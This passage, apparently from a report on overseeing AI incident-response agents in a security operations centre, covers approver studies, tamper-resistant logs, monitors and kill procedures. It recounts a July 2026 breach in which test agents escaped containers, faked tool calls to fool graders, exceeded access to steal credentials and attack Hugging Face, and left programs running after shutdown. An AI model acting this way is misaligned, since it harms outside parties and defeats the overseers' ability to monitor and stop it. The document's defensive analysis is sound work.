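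For FS-1 the planted "malicious" verdicts matter more, because the approver has to notice that the agent has mistaken harmless activity for an attack. The agent made no measurable difference here, since the gap between 54% and 48% may well be chance. But analysts still accepted about half of the wrong verdicts, far more than the 20% assumed for the attentive approver. Each analyst judged one such email, and the 95% Wilson interval for the 54% runs from about 41% to 66%. The emails Bono chose for this test were probably harder than average, since the control group misjudged only 35% of the other harmless ones.

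Bono concludes that a SOC gains little from having analysts recheck what the agent has cleared. This seems too strong, because analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54% of the attacks it had cleared, and a SOC that skips the check would catch none of them. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The participants also only labelled emails and didn't have to make decisions such as whether to take a server offline.

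Earlier trials of AI assistants measured overall performance, which is weak evidence of how people handle a wrong recommendation. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found that administrators with Microsoft's assistant were about 35% more accurate and 30% faster. In the user study of *ContextBuddy* (2025), an assistant that suggests relevant context for an alert, non-experts became 21% more accurate and 24% faster.

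### What analysts do in working SOCs

Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted a command explained (31% of questions) or help with writing (22%). Only 4% of the requests asked for a direct answer, according to Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4*. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the work, adds in its *AI cybersecurity study* that analysts preferred evidence and context to make their own decisions.

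This is encouraging, but GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems and could not propose actions for approval. Singh and colleagues classified the analysts' questions but not GPT-4's answers, so the study cannot show whether analysts noticed when GPT-4 was wrong. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data.

A newer field study used an actual agent. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university SOC, where two doctoral students worked as analysts and built an agent that gathers evidence and drafts reports with read-only tools. Other experienced analysts could use it in the last four months, and they reused its output in the closing report in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time per ticket. Banstola and colleagues attribute the high reuse largely to output that was easy to check,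 such as screenshots of each lookup.

A reuse rate of 90% could mean that the agent was usually right or that analysts had stopped checking. Distinguishing between these explanations would require known mistakes in the agent's output, but the researchers ran no controlled experiment because they wanted to disturb the SOC's work as little as possible. Other research suggests that the output would contain mistakes. Banstola and colleagues cite a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by AI alone often omitted critical details or introduced errors. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites research, possibly the same study, in which experts usually preferred AI-assisted summaries, although more than half of those summaries needed factual corrections.

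### Approvals outside the SOC

The largest test of human approvers comes from software development, so applying its results to incident response is an inference. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

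The testers worked in a test environment, where a disaster would have had no consequences for them, and an analyst responsible for FS-1 would presumably take more care. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces most of these prompts. But the testers could see the dangerous command in the prompt, while an analyst can't tell from a request to isolate a server whether that server is healthy or compromised.

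Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. As in the worked example, this figure cannot show how many approvals were mistakes, since most prompts are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they look harder at occasional, larger decisions, though they may just have more opinions about a plan.

In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did everyday and professional tasks with agents that had been secretly compromised. Fewer than one in ten noticed anything odd when the only warning was a static notice, compared with about a quarter when an alert interrupted them. Technical experts did no better than others. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the system more because it displayed warnings.

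In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they were about as confident on tasks they judged badly as on tasks they judged well. An analyst could make the same mistake with FS-1 by confirming that the stolen account logged in and that data is leaving the server, but not checking whether the destination is the company's new backup site.

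### Why the agent's summary is not enough

An approver who reads only the agent's summary inherits its errors. If the agent has mistaken a backup for theft, the summary describes a theft, and careful reading will not reveal the backup. Let v be the share of wrong requests whose error is visible in the material the approver can see, and a the share of visible errors that she notices. The share she catches is

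c = v × a.

If the summary hides the error in five of the ten wrong requests, v is 0.5, and even a fully attentive approver catches only five. Showing the approver raw evidence raises v. For example, the firewall record for FS-1 gives the real address and amount of data, which the agent may have reported wrongly. Adding independent data raises v further, because an accurate record can still look like theft. In this case, only the company's calendar of planned changes shows the error.

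Analysts in Bono's study missed nearly half of the attacks that the agent had cleared, even though they could open the full text and attachments of every email.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how extra evidence affects approvers' decisions. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse the actions of an office agent. In a typical scenario, the agent asked to send a file to an approved auditor, but several steps earlier it had filled the file with data that the user had said must not leave. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The evidence came from a separate recorder, not from the agent's own account.

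| What the screen showed | Wrong requests approved | Right requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with related steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

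Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Linking the facts may also have helped, but the effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval that runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase and so includes no effect.

The fuller screens also led people to refuse more right requests, though this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters in a SOC because right requests are far more common than wrong ones. With 10 wrong requests out of 200 a day, the last screen would stop about three more wrong actions than the first, but would also block about 11 more right ones. If wrongly isolating a server costs $500,000 and wrongly refusing to isolate one costs $200,000, as in the previous section, the last screen saves money only when more than about 7% of requests are wrong. A SOC that measures only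 the mistakes its approvers let through would not detect the extra refusals.

The volunteers were not security staff, and half of the requests they saw were unsafe. People who see only one wrong request in 20 may pay less attention.

### Fewer requests

The simplest remedy for fatigue is to ask less often. When the tired approver sees all 200 requests, seven wrong actions run. Suppose fixed rules let low-impact requests through without her, and the lighter load restores her catch rate to 80%. If the rules let k wrong requests through, the number of wrong actions that run is

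k + 0.2(10 − k) = 2 + 0.8k,

which is less than seven as long as k is six or lower. The SOC would come out ahead even if the rules missed six of the ten, provided that those six were minor, such as isolating one laptop. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending every request to her is not the safest policy. The result comes from a model and has not been tested on people.

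*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that approving actions automatically inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%, which would reduce 200 requests to 32. It is less certain that the approver's attention would recover. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue explains only part of the problem.

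Too many requests can also lead people to switch approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 of them, and prompts that did not explain a command's effect contributed in 31. An analyst who is tired of approval requests should not be able to disable the approval requirement for servers.

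### Planted requests and second reviews

A SOC can measure its approvers' attention by planting wrong requests among the real ones, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. The gateway marks each planted request as a test and never carries it out, even if the approver accepts it. Staff should know that the tests happen but not when.

Planting one mistaken request per shift gives 20 results in about a month. If an approver catches 16, the 95% Wilson interval for her true catch rate is 58% to 92%. If she catches six, it is 15% to 52%. Twenty tests can distinguish an approver who catches 80% of mistakes from one who catches 30%, but not from one who catches 70%. The planted requests have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, such as mistaking a backup for data theft, because an absurd request only tests whether the approver is paying any attention at all. Bono and Anthropic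 both used planted mistakes to measure people's attention, but neither tested whether regular planting improves it.

Planted requests do not measure how often approvers refuse right ones. For that, a second analyst can review a random sample of decisions, including refusals, without seeing what the first analyst decided. The tired approver passes seven wrong requests among 195 approvals a day. If a colleague who catches 80% of mistakes rechecks 20 of those approvals each day, the chance that she finds at least one mistake within five days is about

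1 − (1 − 0.8 × 7/195)^100 ≈ 95%.

The review of completed decisions comes too late to stop an action, but if the approval gate is failing, it shows this within a week. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of Sophos recommends especially close review in the first 90 to 180 days. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests warning signs that are easier to check, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same.

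Asking approvers to write down their reasons is a less reliable check. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from their own systems. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct justification, so a poor written reason does not prove a poor decision.

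### A second model as reviewer

In Anthropic's experiment, a model that checks each command blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous ones (89%). The testers stopped only six of the 116 that the model allowed. If their errors had been unrelated to the model's, they would have stopped about 16. People therefore did worst on the commands that the model missed, and adding their review to the model's checks raised the share of dangerous commands blocked by less than one percentage point.

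These results strongly support using a model as an extra check on coding agents, but they are less relevant to the FS-1 case. Anthropic's checker looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and isolating a healthy server is none of these. The reviewing model needs information about the backup to catch that mistake. Anthropic compared the model with the testers only on the dangerous commands and does not report how often the model blocks harmless ones. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

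A SOC could let a second model refuse requests or send them back with a question, but never approve a server isolation on its own. This model should differ from the agent's and receive the original records instead of the agent's summary.

### Time limits

None of these experiments tested time limits. A minimum viewing time stops an approver from clicking within a second, but it doesn't ensure that she reads the request. The median time per request on Hossain and colleagues' most effective screen was 33 seconds. At that rate, 200 requests a day would take almost two hours, so a 33-second minimum is practical only after the SOC has cut the number of requests. If there is a deadline, the approver may approve a request just to meet it.

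Limiting the length of each approver's turn has slightly better support. The decline after 50 prompts in Anthropic's data is a reason to hand the queue to a colleague well before that point, though the right number for a SOC is unknown.

Another option is to hide the agent's recommendation until the analyst has recorded her own view. Singh and colleagues note that delaying AI output can reduce over-reliance but may lead people to ignore good advice. The delay also makes each decision take longer, so this option suits reviewing closed cases better than responding to an attack in progress.

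### When junior analysts no longer do the basic work

Today's approvers sorted thousands of alerts and learned from them what a backup looks like. If the agent takes over that work, future approvers may lack the experience to question its requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need for oversight.

Nobody appears to have measured this in a SOC over several years. Bono's trial offers limited evidence that practice matters. Analysts with less than a year of experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than their more experienced colleagues, which Bono attributes to the time junior staff spend on this kind of triage. If he is right, even senior analysts get worse at a task after they stop doing it.

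*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends regular exercises without AI and moving people between assisted and unassisted work. A SOC could have each junior analyst investigate a few alerts a week by hand, compare the results with the agent's and discuss the differences with a senior colleague. This uses up some of the time the agent saves. The university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied gave the agent only to analysts who already had good experience, a sensible rule for other SOCs too.

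### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how often security analysts reject a response agent's wrong containment requests. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) sets out a protocol for 40 participants, but it concerns alert triage and leaves the experiment to future work.

A suitable experiment would give working analysts a day's queue of 200 requests to isolate machines and disable accounts, 10 of them wrong. Some of the wrong requests would come from the agent's own misjudgements, such as the one about the backup, and others from planted text. The experimenters would randomly assign the analysts to three groups. One would see only the agent's summary, another would also see raw records and independent data, and a control group would see the data without any recommendation. The experimenters would record wrong requests passed,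 right requests refused and the time taken. They would penalize participants for both delay and outages, so that refusing everything would not earn a good score.

Each group needs about 93 independent decisions on wrong requests to distinguish a catch rate of 50% from one of 70% with 80% power. Decisions by the same analyst are not independent. If their correlation is 0.1 and each analyst makes ten, the requirement rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 177 decisions per group. That takes about 18 analysts per group, or 54 across three groups. Bono recruited three times as many. A single day would not capture the effect of weeks of routine, so a few SOCs would also have to plant wrong requests in their live queues for several months and publish the results.

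## Monitoring, stopping and undoing an agent's actions

Even an attentive analyst will sometimes approve a wrong action, and the agent isolates laptops without her approval. The SOC therefore needs to notice a bad action after it has run, stop the agent before it takes another, and repair the damage. All three depend on a reliable record of what the agent did.

### The log entry for LT-204

The gateway writes an entry for every tool call, including those it refuses. The entry for the isolation of LT-204 could look like this:

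```
entry 58, INC-117, scope version 1

requested    03:30:02, by the gateway's clock
agent        response agent, with certificate and model version
acting for   analyst on duty
data read    record 4411, firewall, with its hash
tool call    isolate_host("LT-204", [4411], 120)
policy       version 12, allowed: laptop, in scope, evidence found,
             no other isolation in the last 10 minutes
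approver     none needed for a laptop
before       online, not isolated
result       03:30:04, endpoint tool confirms; ends 05:30:04
link         hash of entry 57
```

The gateway writes everything above the result before it sends the call. If the gateway crashes halfway, the entry has no result, so an analyst knows to check the laptop. The "before" line is for whoever has to undo the action.

The entry gives the record number and hash of the data the agent read instead of copying the text, which keeps the log small. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents' long reasoning and large inputs produce huge, repetitive logs in which the important events are hard to find.

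### Why the agent must not write its own log

If an agent can edit its log, it can hide a mistake, and so can an attacker who has taken over its computer. The agencies recommend running agents in enclaves that have no write access to logs.

In the July 2026 breach, OpenAI's test agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the software that ran their commands, so a transcript could show one command while the computer ran another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, roughly 7% of which contained faked tool calls. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST".

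The agents were trying to fool an automated grader that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This claim is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

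In the SOC, the gateway runs on a separate computer and sends each entry to a log server that accepts new entries but no edits. It can also chain the entries together. If eᵢ is entry i and H is a hash function, the gateway calculates

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Changing entry 58 would change its hash and every later one. If the gateway copies the latest hash to another system every few minutes, an intruder cannot rewrite older entries without causing a mismatch with the copied hash. The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the gateway wrote it.

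### Comparing the log with the target's own record

The Five Eyes guidance recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. Let G be the set of changes the gateway allowed, and T the set of changes that the target systems recorded under the agent's identity. Ordinary code can compare the two every few minutes:

- A change in G but not in T probably failed. The agent may be reporting that it isolated LT-204 while the laptop is still online.
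- A change in T but not in G bypassed the gateway. Somebody may have stolen the agent's credentials, so this is a reason to stop the agent at once.
- A change in both that is missing from the agent's report means that the report is incomplete or false.

The code should match entries by call number, since clocks differ. It also needs a source that the attacker is unlikely to control. For LT-204, the firewall can confirm that the laptop's traffic stopped at 03:30.

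### Fixed rules

A monitor can raise an alert when an event matches a rule or when the agent departs from its usual behaviour. Rules suit events that should never happen or that need an immediate response.

| Event | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The agent asks to read FS-1's records, gets a refusal and requests a wider scope | Log it |
| The agent repeatedly tries to change a system outside its scope | Refuse, withdraw its permission to change anything and alert an analyst |
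| The agent asks to delete logs | The same |
| A target system records a change that has no gateway entry | Stop the agent |
| Somebody uses a decoy administrator key | Stop the agent |

The first row describes a routine event. A SOC that stopped the agent at every refusal would have stopped it during INC-117 just as it discovered the login to FS-1.

A decoy key is a fake credential that no legitimate task needs. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems. A response agent may come across the decoy while reading evidence, so the alert should trigger only when someone uses the key.

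Rules miss anything their writers did not anticipate. They also miss harmful actions that look legitimate, such as isolating a healthy laptop that is in scope.

### Why baselines work poorly during incidents

A baseline describes how much the agent normally reads, which tools it calls and when. The monitor raises an alert when activity differs greatly from the baseline. The agencies recommend both rules and baselines, but a response agent does its most important work on unusual days, when legitimate activity can trigger an alert. In INC-117, for example, it searches thousands of records at three in the morning and requests access to a server it has never used.

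In a hypothetical example, the agent reads an average of 40 files on a quiet day, with a standard deviation of 10, and 400 on an incident day, with a standard deviation of 100. If the SOC calculates the baseline from quiet days and sets the limit three standard deviations above the average, the limit is 70 files, and nearly every incident triggers an alert about the agent.

If one day in ten is an incident day and the SOC includes them all, the average rises to 76 and the standard deviation to about 113, so the limit becomes 415. A hijacked agent could then read ten times its usual number of files on a quiet day without triggering an alert, and the monitor would still flag about 44% of incident days.

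Separate baselines for each kind and stage of incident would help, although few SOCs have enough serious incidents to calculate them. An attacker could also start a noisy incident to hide what a hijacked agent is doing.

The number of actions an agent takes can be misleading. According to noze, Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack contains 3,779 actions on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July. A monitor that counted actions would have shown a drop on 10 July, the day OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset.

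### Missed misbehaviour and false alarms

Let p be the chance that a suspicious event is real misbehaviour, M the cost of ignoring it if it is real, and F the cost of responding if it is not. Responding is cheaper on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when

p > F / (F + M).

Suppose M is $50,000. If a false alarm costs $25 of an analyst's time, she should look at any event where p is above 0.05%. Stopping the agent by mistake during an intrusion costs more, because the attacker gains time while people take over. If that mistake costs $20,000, the SOC should stop the agent only when p is above about 29%. The monitor therefore needs a low threshold for alerts and a higher one for stopping the agent. When p is between the two thresholds, the gateway can withdraw the agent's permission to make changes but let it continue reading. The alert threshold must be higher than the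 formula suggests if the number of alerts would exhaust the analysts.

A SOC needs error rates to set these thresholds, but neither the Five Eyes agencies nor OpenAI reports how often their recommended monitoring misses misbehaviour or raises false alarms. OpenAI tested a second model, which reviews tool calls, on some of the runs from the breach and says it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. It also says its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made both claims after it knew what to look for, and neither rules out frequent false alarms, because a monitor that flagged everything would also have caught the attack.

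### How late OpenAI detected the July breach

OpenAI had warnings long before the attack. Around 26 May, one of its teams noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. The later events follow, with times in UTC.

| Date | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports an agent scanning OpenAI's research network | Responders trace it to a cyber test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
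| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the package mirror | OpenAI takes the mirror offline and revokes the agents' credentials; cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 9–13 July | The agents prepare and carry out the attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
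| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool reports unusual use of identities inside OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacts Hugging Face, which has already replaced two of them |

The exchange about the credentials showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. The exchange came 11 days after the attack began and a week after it ended.

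The 19 July alert was about the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face breach. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role in the breach only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package mirror in their evidence.

Better detection alone would not have prevented the breach. The people who received the 27 June alert correctly identified its source but let the test continue. OpenAI acknowledges that, in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board.

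The response on 19 July was also slow. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. Responders deleted that account eight hours after the agents created it.

OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. That is too long for a response agent, because an agent working on several incidents could isolate about nine more machines in 30 minutes at the gateway's limit of three isolations in ten minutes. The gateway should immediately withdraw the agent's permission to make changes, and people can then decide whether to stop it completely.

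### Stopping the agent

Suppose that at 04:31, while the request to isolate FS-1 awaits approval, the agent asks to delete the server's file-access records. It has no tool for this, so the call fails, but the request suggests that it is following a planted instruction. The analyst stops it in this order:

1. **Block new tool calls.** One switch in the gateway refuses every call from the agent and its sub-agents, and cancels calls that are waiting. This comes first because it takes effect in one place and does not need the model's cooperation.
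2. **Revoke credentials.** The SOC cancels the agent's certificate and tokens, which closes routes around the gateway. It also replaces any other secrets the agent may have read. The 956 secrets at OpenAI included credentials for the tool that monitored the agents.
3. **Halt sub-agents and anything else the agent started.** METR found that some agents had left small programs that sent information to the message board after the agents themselves had stopped running. The SOC should therefore pause the agent's virtual machines and look for scheduled tasks and new accounts.
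4. **Preserve the state.** The SOC saves the memory and disk of the paused machines, the model's inputs and the list of waiting calls before it deletes or restarts anything.
5. **Hand over to people.** The gateway lists every action the agent finished, started or planned, and the shift lead gives each open task to a named person.

Malware on the agent's computer could start destroying evidence when its calls fail, so software should run the first three steps within seconds of each other. Any analyst on duty should be able to start them without approval, and the agent should not be able to restart itself.

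The third step can take much longer than the others. OpenAI spent the first hours of 20 July stopping six groups of containers that its models had created, removing 22 administrator accounts and disabling 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July it had received reports that all work with the model family had been shut down, but it later found another version and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt every test of a given type at once. This step is much easier for a SOC that has a complete registry of its agents.

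### Reconstructing what the agents did

The SOC cannot repair the damage until it knows what the agent changed, which was very difficult to work out after the July breach. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and most of the transcripts were extremely long.

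OpenAI's transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Most transcripts also had gaps, partly because container resets had erased recent activity. METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

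The message board may not be intact. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access that could have let them edit it. METR considers significant changes unlikely but cannot rule them out.

METR had far too much text for three people to analyze, so it had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the work, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The model missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. Its search for faked tool calls found 96 transcripts but missed several other cases. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

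METR still thinks the investigation could not have been done in the time available without AI. But some questions remain open, including why many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, which left out the attack on its own systems and the quality of its response.

One response agent produces far less data than 1,200 test agents. A SOC can also easily avoid some of METR's problems by recording the exact time of each call in a log stored outside the agent's computer.

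### Undoing three actions

Undoing an action is a new change to a live system, so it needs its own policy check and log entry. A person should decide whether to undo the action, because an agent that misjudged laptop LT-204 may also misjudge whether it is safe to release.

**Releasing an isolated host.** If laptop LT-204 turns out to be healthy, an analyst releases it with one command and checks that it can connect again. If it was infected, somebody has to clean it before releasing it. A colleague may have isolated the same laptop for another reason in the meantime, so the endpoint tool should record each isolation separately. That way, cancelling the agent's isolation does not cancel the colleague's.

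**Restoring a disabled account.** Enabling the employee's account again also takes one command, but the attacker still knows her password. Before enabling the account, the help desk has to set a new password, end all open sessions and remove any login device or email forwarding rule that the attacker added. If the agent disabled the wrong person's account, the "before" line shows which permissions to restore. Scheduled jobs that failed in the meantime will need a restart.

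The agent in INC-117 can only quarantine emails, because a permanent deletion cannot be undone. Suppose a SOC instead gives its agent a tool that permanently deletes phishing emails, and the agent deletes a genuine contract that arrived this morning. Last night's backup does not contain it. The log can show what the agent deleted and when, and the company can ask the sender for another copy, but the original message and its delivery details are gone.

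The Five Eyes guidance also recommends being able to roll an agent back to an earlier version that worked well. A rollback may prevent further mistakes after a bad model update, but it does not reconnect a laptop that the agent has already isolated.

### When the response is only half finished

Stopping the agent at 04:31 leaves the response to INC-117 incomplete.

| Action | State at 04:31 | What happens if nobody takes over |
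|---|---|---|
| Isolate LT-204 | Done, until 05:30 | The timer runs out and the malware reconnects |
| Disable the employee's account | Done, but a session on FS-1 is still open | The attacker notices the lockout and hurries to copy files |
| Isolate FS-1 | Request cancelled | Data continues to leave the server |
| Quarantine the phishing email | Done in 6 of 14 mailboxes | Another employee opens the attachment |

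The company may now be worse off than if the agent had done nothing, because the attacker knows about the response and still has access to the server. The analyst should first decide whether to isolate FS-1 by hand, then renew the isolation of LT-204.

The SOC can reduce this danger by combining actions that belong together, such as disabling an account and ending all its sessions, in a single tool. The gateway could also let any call in progress finish before the block takes effect.

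The Five Eyes agencies recommend testing the procedures for a compromised agent but give no target times. OpenAI's figure of five and a half hours comes from a real emergency in a much larger system, so it is a poor target for a SOC. The SOC could stop the agent at a random point in a simulated incident and measure how long each tool keeps accepting its calls, how many of its programs are still running, and how long analysts need to work out the state of every affected system without its help.

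The drill should include a night when nobody answers the alert. OpenAI is working on a mechanism that automatically ends a test in that case. Ending a test harms nobody, but shutting down a response agent completely leaves the attacker unopposed. A safer default is to withdraw the agent's permission to make changes, keep isolated systems isolated, and page the next person on the list.
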